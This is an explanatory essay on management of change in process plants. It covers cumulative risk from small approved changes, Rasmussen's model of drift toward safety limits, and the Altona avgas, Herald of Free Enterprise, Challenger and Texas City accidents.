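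### Paperwork and small changes

Six reviewers and a HAZOP may seem excessive for a job that takes a technician one day. People often object that MOC turns into paperwork, with trivial changes waiting in the same queue as serious ones. The objection is reasonable, because people who sign dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. A slow procedure also gives staff a reason to avoid it, for example by describing a change as a replacement in kind.

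But the amount of physical work is a poor guide to the risk. The new trim would have fitted inside the old valve, but it would have left the drum without adequate protection. Somebody has to ask the basic questions about a change to find out whether it is trivial. The *Loss Prevention Bulletin* had given similar advice soon after Flixborough, telling companies to check even the smallest spending proposals for effects on their safeguards.

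The depth of the review can still vary. Under OSHA's guidelines, a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough when the impact of a change is "minor and well understood", provided that the people affected hear about it. This answers much of the objection, since a short set of questions can apply to every change while only some changes go on to a full team. It works if the person with the checklist can recognise a problem that needs a specialist. In the valve example, a checklist with the question "Does this change increase the maximum flow into any vessel?" would probably have been enough to send the request to the process engineer.

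### Earlier changes to the same safeguard

The five matters in the American rule do not include the effect of earlier changes on the safeguards involved, so a reviewer can address all five by considering only the change described on the form.

Suppose the company in the example makes two smaller changes instead. It first raises the upstream pressure by about 10%, which increases the flow through the fully open valve from 11,000 to 12,100 kg an hour. The relief valve can discharge 12,500, so the reviewers approve the change, but nobody updates the relief calculation. Two years later, another engineer proposes a trim with 8% more capacity. The reviewers use the old calculation, get a maximum flow of 11,900, and approve that change too. With both changes in place, the maximum flow is actually about 13,000, which is more than the relief valve can discharge.

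The duty to update the process safety information should prevent this mistake. If the first team had recorded the new pressure and recalculated the flow, the second team would have seen that the relief valve was too small. Under the rule's wording, a careful reviewer could also read "impact on safety and health" to include the combined effect of both changes. But the rule does not require anyone to look for the earlier change.

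Even with accurate records, a reviewer still needs to know which state of the plant to use as the baseline for judging a proposal. If the baseline is the plant as it stands today, each review may find only a slight loss of safety margin. A comparison with the original design basis would show the total loss. Companies can add that comparison to their own review forms, but the American rule leaves the review of accumulated changes mainly to the process hazard analysis, which companies must update at least every five years.

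## How can changes that each pass review add up to a hazard?

Better records would have prevented the mistake in the valve example. But a company can keep good records, review every change competently and still end up with too little protection. This can happen in four ways, and several can occur at the same plant.

### Limits, baselines, shared safeguards and interactions

In the simplest case, the review limits the size of each change but not the total. Suppose a company approves any change that raises the chance of a particular accident by no more than 10%. Twenty-five changes that each raise it by the full 10% would all be approved, but together they would make the accident more than ten times as likely (1.1 to the power of 25 is about 10.8). A site that makes one such change a month would reach that level in about two years. A later section describes a similar test in American nuclear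 rules, based on a "minimal increase" in risk.

If reviewers judge each proposal against the plant as it stands at the time, the baseline moves with every change, and each reviewer sees only a 10% rise in risk and misses the tenfold increase. Reviewers need to use the current plant to calculate the risk, but a fixed standard to judge whether the result is acceptable.

Separate reviews can also rely on the same safeguard. One team approves a higher operating pressure because an operator will respond to the alarm. Another allows a faulty level trip to stay out of service for a month because the same operator will watch the gauge. A third installs a valve that this operator must close by hand if a pump fails. Each decision may be reasonable, but a single upset could require the operator to do all three at once. Equipment can be overcommitted in a similar way. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective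 revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), guidance from a British-based chemical engineering body, gives the example of safety systems that have to act more often than their designers assumed, a subtle change that a company may never have assessed through MOC.

Finally, two changes can be harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, a plant might switch to a new gasket material that suits its solvent, then later add a little of a second solvent that the old gaskets would have tolerated but the new ones do not. Adding up lost margins would not reveal this problem, because neither change alone reduces a margin. Somebody has to think of the combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty changes form 190 pairs. A training presentation from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) covers a similar near miss, in which several "seemingly innocent" changes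 to a catalyst system had a combined effect.

### A numerical example

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how much a set of safeguards reduces the risk of an accident. The analyst starts with the frequency of an upset that could lead to the accident, then multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard will fail when needed:

accident frequency = upset frequency × P(operator fails) × P(relief fails) × P(trip fails)

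In this illustrative example, an upset raises the pressure in a vessel once every ten years on average. The operator fails to respond in time on one occasion in ten, the relief system fails one time in ten, and the automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. The vessel bursts only if all three fail, so the frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. This is a tenth of the company's target maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year.

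Over several years the company approves four changes, each of which doubles one of the four factors. It gives the operator a second unit to watch. It raises the throughput, which leaves the relief system with less spare capacity. It tests the trip every two years instead of every year, and it switches to a raw material that causes more upsets.

| State of the plant | Upsets a year | Operator fails | Relief fails | Trip fails | Accidents per 100,000 years |
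|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Busier operator | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Tighter relief margin | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Trip tested half as often | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 8 |
| More upsets | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 16 |

The company could make the changes in any order. After three of them, the frequency would be 8 accidents per 100,000 years, still within the target, and the fourth would raise it to 16. No change is worse than the others, but the last looks like the dangerous one because it takes the frequency over the target. It also adds more accidents than the first, 8 per 100,000 years compared with 1, because the other safeguards are weaker by then.

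A reviewer who calculates the frequency with up-to-date figures will see that the fourth change pushes it above the target, but one who takes the other three figures from the original study will get 2 in 100,000 every time and approve all four changes. Rounding can also hide the problem. Analysts often choose LOPA probabilities to the nearest power of ten, so someone might still enter 0.1 for an operator who now fails one time in five.

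The trip's probability of failure depends on how often technicians test it. A trip does nothing in normal running, so it can break without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. If it fails at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability that it has failed by t years after a successful test is about λt, as long as λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, where T is the interval between tests in years. An upset could come at any point in the interval, so the relevant figure is the average, about λT/2. With λ at 0.02 a year, annual testing gives 0.01, and testing every two years gives 0.02. The rule is approximate because it assumes that the test finds every fault and that technicians repair the trip at once.

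Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that, at the higher throughput, the relief system can cope with an upset only if the operator has already cut the feed. If the operator misses the alarm, the relief system fails too, so the analyst can no longer count it as separate protection. With all four changes in place, the frequency becomes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 80 in 100,000 a year. This is eight times the target and five times the figure the analyst would get by treating the safeguards as independent.

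### The 1999 aviation fuel contamination

Changes at a real refinery are rarely this simple. The contaminated fuel in Kerin's Australian case was aviation gasoline (avgas), a fuel for piston-engined aircraft, from Mobil's Altona refinery in Melbourne. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Systemic Investigation into Fuel Contamination* (2001) reconstructs what happened.

The refinery made the main ingredient of avgas by reacting isobutane with butylene, using sulphuric acid as a catalyst. Some acid remained in the liquid that left the reactor and could corrode the distillation towers downstream, so the refinery washed the liquid with caustic (an alkaline solution) and then with water. To neutralise any acid still left, it injected Neutramine D, which contained the alkaline chemical ethylene diamine. Staff expected surplus ethylene diamine to dissolve in the water they drained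 from the top of the first tower.

The caustic wash had two circulation pumps, one in use and one spare. On 20 September 1999 the refinery took one out for overhaul because its impellers were worn. The other had been cutting out since August, and on 5 October staff halved its flow to 150 cubic metres a day, below the alarm limit of 200. That pump broke down on 2 November, so they connected a smaller one from another part of the unit. The overhauled pump returned three days later, but a leaking control valve then caused more trouble, and the flow did not return to its normal range until 20 November.

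Because the caustic wash was weaker, more acid reached the tower. A contractor managed corrosion there by measuring the pH of the drained water and adjusting the dose of Neutramine D to keep the pH between 8 and 10. On 10 November the pH was 4.8, and staff found that the injection pump had stopped working. The contractor raised the dose from 8 to 25 millilitres a minute that day, and kept it at 40 or more from 15 to 24 November.

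Other parts of the unit were also running abnormally. For nearly all of October and November, the reactor had too little isobutane relative to its other feed, which can produce unwanted compounds. The drier that removed water from recycled isobutane worked only intermittently, and the acid analyser kept failing. A corrosion probe at the top of the tower was out of action, and the contractor's reports noted a request to replace it three months in a row. ATSB concluded that the refinery could have managed any one of these changes but had no effective way to identify their combined effect.

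Ethylene diamine dissolves much more in water than in fuel, but a small proportion stays in the fuel. The higher dose therefore increased the risk of contamination, although it may not fully explain the contamination that occurred. In September 1998, the refinery had made avgas while injecting the chemical at 40 millilitres a minute, and no widespread contamination was discovered. ATSB thought it likely that conditions in the unit in late 1999 had also made it harder to remove the chemical, but it did not establish which conditions were responsible. It also suggested that rainwater in the storage tanks might have washed the chemical out of the 1998 fuel. It is therefore plausible, though unproven, that the changes interacted to cause the contamination.

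The contaminated batches passed all specification tests, because none of the tests could detect ethylene diamine at such low concentrations. In aircraft, the chemical reacted with copper and brass parts to form a sticky black deposit, which clogged fuel pumps and filters. It had also made a carburettor needle stick in the Cessna that lost power on 21 December. Mobil stopped distributing the fuel that evening.

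Australia's aviation regulator first told operators to inspect their aircraft and flush the fuel systems with clean avgas. Flushing neither removed the deposit reliably nor stopped more from forming, and nobody yet had a suitable test for the chemical. On 10 January 2000 the regulator grounded every aircraft that might have used the fuel, until its owner either showed that it had not or cleaned and tested it by an effective method. Mobil and BP had both sold Altona avgas, and it had gone to airfields across eastern Australia. Phelan, reporting at the time, put the number of grounded aircraft at up to 5,000, more than half of the country's piston-engined fleet. So many were grounded because the fuel had spread widely and it was hard to prove that an aircraft was safe. About 1,000 were back in service by 3 February, according to FlightGlobal. Few engines failed, and ATSB found that the contamination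 had injured nobody.

### Which changes the refinery had reviewed

Kerin presents the case as one of cumulative changes, which are hard to track because their consequences may not be obvious. Not all of these changes had passed a formal MOC review, because the refinery adopted Neutramine D in 1991 and its formal MOC procedure dates from 1995. The team that introduced the chemical checked that it controlled corrosion and did not leave harmful salt deposits. Mobil and the contractor assumed that the surplus chemical would leave with the water, but nobody tested this.

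Mobil's procedure covered replacing a pump with a different type, but it did not make clear whether it applied to temporary or unplanned changes. The engineers discussed the smaller pump among themselves instead of using the formal procedure, although they had first considered the pump four weeks before they needed it. The process engineer correctly predicted that a weaker caustic wash would let more acid through and that the tower would need more Neutramine D. He expected the specification tests to detect any effect on the fuel.

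The contractor's increase in the dose did not go through MOC either. The process engineer accepted it, partly because the refinery had used similar doses before. The ATSB found that Mobil and the contractor did not agree on who was responsible for considering effects further downstream. Much of the other work on the unit consisted of repairs and day-to-day adjustments.

The case is therefore better evidence about changes that competent people judge one at a time than about formal MOC, but it did involve several of the mechanisms described above. Past doses had become a baseline that made the new dose seem normal. The engineer also relied on the same inadequate safeguard, the specification tests, both when he considered the smaller pump and when he accepted the higher dose.

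A formal review might not have prevented the contamination. The ATSB thought an effective MOC process would have made someone more likely to consider the effect on the fuel. But the refinery's hazard studies covered explosions, toxic releases and injuries to workers, not whether the product could endanger an aircraft. The investigators therefore doubted that the refinery's MOC procedure, even if it had existed in 1991, would have identified the introduction of Neutramine D as a hazard.

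The refinery had also missed an earlier chance to find the problem. In April 1999, dead bacteria from its avgas tanks clogged fuel filters at airfields, and Mobil found that water in the tanks had a pH of 10. An internal team recommended investigating corrosion inhibitors and other possible sources of the water, and checking the pH of water drained from the tanks. Ethylene diamine makes water strongly alkaline, so these checks might have revealed it, but the staff responsible had received no test results by the end of the year.

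ATSB later recommended that Mobil review its understanding of how the refinery's processes affected one another, and look systematically for harmful outcomes as part of MOC. It also asked Mobil to make practical checks that its finished products were safe. In its published reply, Mobil said that it tested every batch against the specification and had improved its MOC and product-quality procedures. The contaminated batches had also met the specification, so the improved procedures mattered more than the tests.

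### Do good reviewers already consider the whole plant?

An experienced engineer might object that competent reviewers already look beyond the change on the form. HSE advises them to, and the safety engineer in the valve example did so by checking the flare. In the numerical example, a reviewer with current figures for all four factors would have refused the last change. Good reviewers can catch accumulated risk if records are up to date, the effect shows up in a calculation and the company has set a limit on the total.

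In practice, companies divide the work among specialists. *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications* (Olsen, 2022) describes an MOC review as the sum of many separate reviews by different disciplines. Someone first has to decide which reviews a change needs, and if that person overlooks a review, it does not happen. Olsen recommends involving specialists even in small changes. This should improve the assessment of each change, but the engineer who checks a relief valve may still not know about the operator's extra workload. The four changes in the numerical example could easily go to four different departments.

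The process engineer at Altona traced his pump's effects through the tower to the finished fuel, but then relied on tests that could not detect the contaminant. To avoid this mistake, somebody would have needed to ask what the tests measured and whether the refinery had ever confirmed that the surplus chemical came out with the water.

Whole-plant studies also have limits. The IChemE Safety Centre reports that repeated HAZOPs tend to find fewer significant problems after two or three rounds, and that companies may not have understood the cumulative effect of creeping changes. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners and does not show how often such studies miss an accumulated risk. Later rounds may find less partly because earlier ones dealt with most of the problems.

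Even a reviewer who sees the total may find it hard to refuse the fourth change in the numerical example. Its proposer can fairly ask why the company approved three others that were just as bad, and production pressure, the subject of the next section, makes refusal harder. It may be better to accept the new raw material and reverse one of the earlier changes. For instance, returning to annual tests of the trip would bring the frequency back to 8 in 100,000. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse the latest proposal cannot do this.

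## Why do organisations drift toward the limits of safe operation?

Production pressure affects both the reviewer who has to refuse a fourth change and everyday choices that may never reach a reviewer, such as how long to put off a repair or how closely to watch a gauge. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, explains how such choices can add up. Much later writing on the subject builds on his model.

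### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen pictures an organisation's work as a point moving within three boundaries. The company fails economically if the point crosses the first, and staff will not accept the workload if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident if nobody can reverse it in time.

People have considerable freedom within these boundaries because no procedure can specify every detail of a job. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions. Staff try different ways of working as conditions change, and Rasmussen compares the resulting variation to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

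Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. These pressures turn random variation in how the work is done into drift away from economic failure and excessive workload, and toward the limit of safe operation. This can happen even if nobody wants less safety. The benefit of a shortcut that saves an hour is visible the same day, while the safety margin it uses up may not matter for years.

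Rasmussen believed that this kind of migration, rather than a coincidence of independent failures, caused several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Flixborough. The Flixborough court had reached the opposite conclusion about Flixborough. Rasmussen is persuasive about production pressure, since the wish to resume production led Nypro's managers to overlook the danger of the bypass. But they installed the bypass within a few days, so gradual migration better describes the smaller changes at the works.

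### How working safeguards hide a broken one

Engineers call the use of several independent safeguards defence in depth. It gives good protection, but Rasmussen noted that when somebody breaches one safeguard, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. The limit of safe behaviour for each person therefore depends on what other people have done to the other safeguards, which that person may not know.

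In the earlier pressure vessel example, if the operator ignored every alarm but the other safeguards were unchanged, the vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years instead of once in 100,000, which is just within the company's target. If a technician had also left the trip disconnected, it would burst about once in 100 years. The operator would behave the same way in both cases and notice no difference on an ordinary day. Even with the trip disconnected, the plant would have about a three-in-four chance of running for 30 years without the vessel bursting.

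Rasmussen concluded that safeguards are likely to degenerate over time wherever the pressure to cut costs dominates. Eventually a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger an accident. Preventing that variation would probably only delay the accident until something else triggered it. He therefore thought that investigators learn little about how to improve a system by looking for the last person who made a mistake.

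### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

The British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, and 193 people died. The ferry had sailed with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and water flooded the vehicle deck.

Rasmussen's diagram of the accident begins much earlier and covers six areas of decision-making: ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and ship operation. The shipyard had added equipment, which made the ship heavier. Truck companies routinely sent overloaded vehicles, and the people managing passengers let too many aboard. All of this reduced the ship's stability.

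Meanwhile, operations managers had transferred the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. At high tide the ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew had to change the docking procedure and pump in ballast water to lower the bow. The managers also issued the standing orders and put the crew under time pressure. The diagram links these conditions to unsafe rules of thumb on board.

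An investigator can easily draw these connections afterwards, but at the time the people responsible worked in separate departments and companies, each trying to do a local job cheaply. The person scheduling the ships had no particular reason to think about the weight of the trucks. Rasmussen argues that such people are very unlikely to see the whole picture during their daily work. The transfer to Zeebrugge also resembles a change that MOC should catch at a chemical plant, because the company was using existing equipment for a new duty.

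### Challenger, Nimrod and other accounts of drift

NASA engineers and managers already knew about the problem that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket failed, and hot gas escaped. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion of the main O-rings on 14 of the 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster, including nine of the last ten. They had also found erosion of the backup rings. NASA classed the O-rings as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. That classification should have held up launches, but managers repeatedly waived the restriction because earlier missions had succeeded.

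One of the booster managers later explained that NASA accepted and expected the erosion, so it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. They had seen "no significant difference in risk from previous launches". This is the moving baseline problem again, inside a formal approval process. NASA compared each launch with earlier ones that had survived erosion, when the baseline should have been a launch in which the seals worked properly.

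On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for about −1°C. The engineers had too little test data to know whether the O-rings would work below 12°C, and those who objected to launching had to produce evidence for their concern. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, in which engineers who had once needed to show that a flight was safe now had to show that it was unsafe.

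Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of this decision. In her account, competent people sincerely believed the launch was safe because, over years of flights, they had come to see the erosion as acceptable. She rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly traded safety against the schedule. NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003 after a piece of insulating foam punctured its wing. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and the agency had downgraded the problem only months before the accident.

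The loss of the RAF Nimrod involved less deliberation, because nobody had plotted the rise in its fuel leaks. The annual count rose fourfold over 23 years, to around 40, an average increase of little more than one leak each year. If leaks occur independently, an annual count of 25 will typically vary by about five through chance, so anyone comparing one year with the next would have seen mostly noise. A graph covering the whole period would have shown the rise, but not how many leaks the aircraft could tolerate.

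Scott Snook, who studied how American fighters accidentally shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, describes "practical drift". Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts his explanation with Rasmussen's. Snook argues that drift occurs because local units adapt central rules to suit their own work, and their practices gradually move apart. Each unit's version may work well until the units have to depend on one another. Technicians at Flixborough had similarly developed different habits, releasing excess pressure at different points during start-up.

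Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" is closer to Rasmussen's model, and emphasises that competition moves an organisation toward the limit in small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify. These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different precautions. Snook's implies that a company should regularly compare what its shifts and contractors actually do, while Vaughan's implies that such comparisons will not help much if the people who see an anomaly have already learnt to call it normal.

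### Why extra margin gets used up

Rasmussen expected that if organisations added more margin to counter drift, people would adapt and use it up, as he thought drivers had done with anti-lock brakes. Some traffic researchers think this happens because people try to keep their perceived level of risk constant, but Rasmussen thought people respond to how well they seem to be controlling the task. If a car still feels controllable, the driver goes faster. A company that fits a larger relief valve may likewise raise production until the valve is only just large enough again.

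Adding margin can even reduce safety. Safety near a limit depends on how much room people have to recover from a mistake. If a redesign adds margin but makes the loss of control more sudden, people may drift back toward the limit and no longer be able to recover there. The literature that Sedlar and colleagues review also describes how staff may treat a new protective measure as the solution to a known hazard, and then skip older precautions to save time.

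Safety campaigns push behaviour back from the limit, but Rasmussen pointed out that the company has to keep up the pressure indefinitely. He preferred to identify the limits of safe operation explicitly, show them to workers and let them practise coping near those limits. He also thought that operating close to a known limit could be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

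Much of the information for this is already in a process plant's hazard analysis. Rasmussen wanted companies to state the assumptions of that analysis openly and use them as specifications for running the plant. Staff could then update the analysis with real data on equipment failures, maintenance and human performance. In the pressure vessel example, the operator would see the condition of the trip and the relief system as well as the pressure.

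### Simulations of drift

Rasmussen described his model in words and diagrams. Morrison and Wears turned it into a computer model using system dynamics, a method that represents how quantities feed back on one another. In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2021), they report that their simulations of a variety of scenarios reproduced the behaviour he described.

Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) explain Morrison and Wears's model in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* and extend it to shipping companies. The model uses a single vertical scale, with greater safety at the top, and combines the economic and workload boundaries into one. A company cannot know where the true safety boundary lies until it has an accident, so it works to an estimated boundary some way above the true one. Efficiency pressure pushes the company's operating point down, and safety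 pressure pushes it up. Ordinary variation in the work sometimes takes the operating point below the estimated boundary, which counts as a near miss.

After a near miss in the model, managers immediately move the operating point back up. But the company has also found that it can go that low without an accident, so it lowers its estimate of the boundary. Suppose accidents happen below 20 on the scale and the company tries to stay above 40. A dip to 35 alarms everybody, but 35 then becomes the limit, and later dips to 36 or 37 no longer cause concern. Managers also come to expect the savings they made at the lower level and adjust the efficiency target accordingly.

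Nizar and colleagues treated workload separately and distinguished managers on shore from crews at sea. In one scenario, the managers did not know about all the shortcuts that crews took to reduce their workload. In the other, the managers knew about the shortcuts and considered them when balancing safety against efficiency. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times for each of four periods.

| Simulated period | Average accidents, shortcuts partly hidden | Average accidents, shortcuts known | Reduction |
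|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The results varied enough between runs that the one-year difference could be due to chance, but the longer-term differences are far too large to be. The simulated companies drift quickly. They start in balance and have relatively few accidents in the first year. After that, accidents occur at a roughly steady rate of about 0.9 a year with hidden shortcuts and a little over 0.5 with known ones.

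The quantities in the model have no physical units, and Nizar and colleagues based the variables on theory and assumptions, without data from shipping companies, so these numbers are not forecasts for real ships. The two sets of simulations show that Rasmussen's mechanism is coherent and can produce drift under plausible rules, but they do not show whether companies follow those rules.

### The review of 33 studies

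Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 separate results and kept 33 that applied the idea of normalization of deviance to safety in high-risk industries. Nearly half of these concerned healthcare. Other fields included oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, rail, firefighting and food processing.

They sorted what these papers described into seven components: risk normalization, production pressure, the design of procedures and the work environment, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and the response to early warnings. In their framework, a deviation that causes no harm makes the risk seem smaller, which encourages further deviation. The cycle continues until somebody intervenes or a serious loss occurs. In one rail study, for example, drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals to keep trains moving faster, which made them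 more likely to pass a stop signal.

Barkett and colleagues cite the review when they argue that AI companies are prone to drift. They write that it found consistent evidence in every sector for the four mechanisms they describe. However, two of these, organisational structure blocking information and the erosion of independent oversight, are not among the review's seven components.

The review is also weaker evidence than this suggests. It classifies 13 of its 33 papers as conceptual, and most of the rest examine accidents, incidents or malpractice claims. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal tool to assess the papers' quality, because such tools do not suit conceptual work, and they call their framework preliminary. They also selected papers that already used the concept. The review therefore shows that researchers in many industries find the idea useful, including for the Texas City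 refinery accident, but it cannot show how common drift is. The University of Aberdeen, where Sedlar worked on the review, says that comprehensive research on how normalization develops in the energy industry is still lacking.

Pressure may not always do harm, either. The survey study *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action* found that low to moderate performance pressure may make people feel more accountable for safety. The effect seemed to turn harmful above about 3.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, a range the researchers treat as approximate, and the average firm was below it. If that range is broadly right, drift depends on how strong the pressure is, and a company with ordinary production targets is not necessarily moving toward an accident.

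### Can anyone observe drift before an accident?

Critics can object that Rasmussen's third boundary is visible only after somebody has crossed it, so telling managers to stay away from it is not much help. Rasmussen partly agreed. He thought engineers could identify the conditions for safe operation in advance at process plants, where the hazards are well defined, but that doing so for less structured work was still a research problem.

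Flixborough supports this distinction. Before the restart, a competent engineer could have calculated that the bypass was too weak, but nobody could have worked out as precisely how long the works could manage without a works engineer.

Drift is also hard to monitor in software. Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that many useful measurements are shares of a total, such as the division of effort between tasks. When one share rises, others must fall, so a monitoring system can fail to distinguish a harmless shift in priorities from a loss of safety. The software's structure also keeps changing, so the measurements may be out of date before a rare failure can show whether they work.

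Another objection is that someone who knows the outcome can, in hindsight, pick out the decisions that led to it and call them drift, while similar decisions elsewhere look like sensible adaptation. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the failure. But some of the evidence exists before the accident. NASA had records of O-ring erosion, and the Nimrod's leaks could have been counted.

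They also suggest a way to tell drift from learning. An organisation that is learning should change its safety policies in response to new safety information, while one that is drifting will tend to relax them in response to competition. A plant could apply this test by checking whether each increase in an operating limit followed new inspection data or a new production target.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has counted the organisations that drifted just as far without an accident, so nobody can say how well drift predicts one. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.

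Defence in depth makes it hard to judge from accident records how far a plant has drifted. If the trip in the pressure vessel example were disconnected and everything else worked as designed, the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. That is 100 times as often as the designers intended, but the plant would still have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without such an accident.

Inspecting safeguards at working plants is more informative. HSE's offshore photographs of the propped-up refuge and the obstructed spray nozzle show that protection can decay on installations that are still running. To test Rasmussen's explanation, researchers would also need to show that cost and workload pressure caused the decay, and then track similar installations to see how many had accidents.

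## How do changes escape review?

An MOC review can assess only the changes that somebody submits. The first person to encounter a change is often a fitter, operator or contractor with a job to finish, who may not see it as a change. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, shows several ways that changes go unsubmitted. The refinery's MOC policy covered equipment, operating procedures, staffing and occupied buildings, so most of the changes that contributed to the disaster escaped a review that the company's own rules required.

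*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes an explosion that occurred while operators were restarting a 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped liquid in for three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and the liquid ran to a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges, which had a stack open to the air. Liquid poured out of the top of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. Everyone killed was a contractor in or near trailers used as temporary offices for work on another unit. The report covers changes to the drum, the tower, the start-up procedure and the trailers.

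### Parts that seem equivalent

In 1997 the refinery, which then belonged to Amoco, replaced the blowdown drum and stack because of corrosion. It treated this as a replacement in kind, which needs no MOC review. But the old stack had an inside diameter of 36 inches, and the new one was more than three inches narrower. A stack's diameter affects how vapour disperses, so the CSB concluded that the refinery should have reviewed the change.

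Even an identical stack would have been a poor choice. Amoco's safety standard required refineries to connect such drums to a flare or a closed system when they made major modifications, and it had no exemption for replacement in kind. The refinery treated the job as a replacement in kind and so renewed a design that its owner had decided to phase out. Checking that a new part matches the old specification does not show whether the company still accepts that specification.

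A replacement part can also do its main job as well as the old one but lack a useful property that nobody had listed. Gyenes gives the example of car ferries like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Early ferries had bow doors that lifted like a visor, so the captain could see from the bridge whether they were open. Later designs used clam doors, which the captain could not see, and this change never went through an MOC process. Several captains asked for indicator lights, but the company's managers ignored the requests.

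### Changes that nobody calls changes

The written start-up procedure at Texas City required operators to fill the tower until the level transmitter read 50%, or about 6.5 feet of liquid. The transmitter could not measure levels above about 9 feet. The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, the last of which ended in the explosion.

| What happened during the start-up | Number of start-ups out of 19 |
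|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the transmitter's range | 15 |
| Liquid stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure exceeded the alarm setting | 14 |
| Level stayed within range and pressure within the alarm limits | 1 |

The operators overfilled the tower because the level swung sharply during start-up, and they knew that if the bottom ran dry, the furnace that heated the liquid could be seriously damaged. They did not know that too much liquid was also dangerous. Over the 19 start-ups, they ran the tower for more than 50 hours with the high-level alarm active and for only about five with the low-level alarm active.

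BP's policy required an MOC review before anyone revised a start-up procedure or deliberately ran equipment outside its safe operating limits, but managers let operators add, alter and remove steps, or mark them "not applicable". The safe operating limits did not include a maximum level for the tower, so overfilling it did not break any of them. The pressure limit was still 70 psi, although the refinery had lowered the tower's maximum pressure to 40 psi in 2003. BP had a computer program that could report departures from the limits to managers, but nobody had switched that function on. None of the 18 earlier start-ups led to an investigation, even though the pressure had probably opened the relief valves in two of them.

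A change in the liquid had made the transmitter misleading. The instrument measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged weight. Once the liquid covers the weight completely, the reading depends only on the liquid's density, not its level. The CSB's tests showed that a fully submerged transmitter would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. The hot liquid in the tower had a relative density of about 0.55, so the reading was 0.55/0.705, or 78%. As the liquid warmed, it became less dense, so the reading fell while the tower was filling.

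Technicians should have calibrated the transmitter for the hot liquid, but nobody had updated its data sheet since 1975, when the tower was used for a different process with a different feed. The technicians did not normally receive the sheet anyway. A separate high-level alarm could have warned the operators, but its worn parts had jammed.

Earlier incidents should also have drawn attention to the blowdown drum. The CSB found evidence of eight serious incidents involving it between 1994 and 2004. Two caused fires, and six released flammable vapour that formed a cloud at or near ground level. Amoco and BP between them investigated only three of the eight. In one of the 1994 incidents, operators overfilled another tower on the same unit while a faulty level transmitter gave them misleading readings.

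Staffing changes are harder to recognise because they do not alter the plant. In 2001 BP carried out an MOC review when it gave the unit's control-room operator another unit to run. The review called for a simulator or a programme of drills to test how operators would respond to emergencies. BP recorded in April 2003 that it had developed the drills, but its auditors found no evidence of such a programme in 2003 or 2004. BP generally did not review other organisational changes, including budget cuts. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended making MOC reviews compulsory for organisational changes, according to its *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*.

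An unusual operating condition can be as dangerous as a modification. Four years before Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2001) issued a bulletin advising companies to apply MOC to deviations from normal operation as well as to planned changes. One of the bulletin's two cases was a fire in November 1998 at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. A loss of power and steam had disrupted a coking unit, which processes heavy oil residue in tall drums. About 37 hours later, workers opened a drum, expecting a tarry mass to drain out. Hot petroleum vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people.

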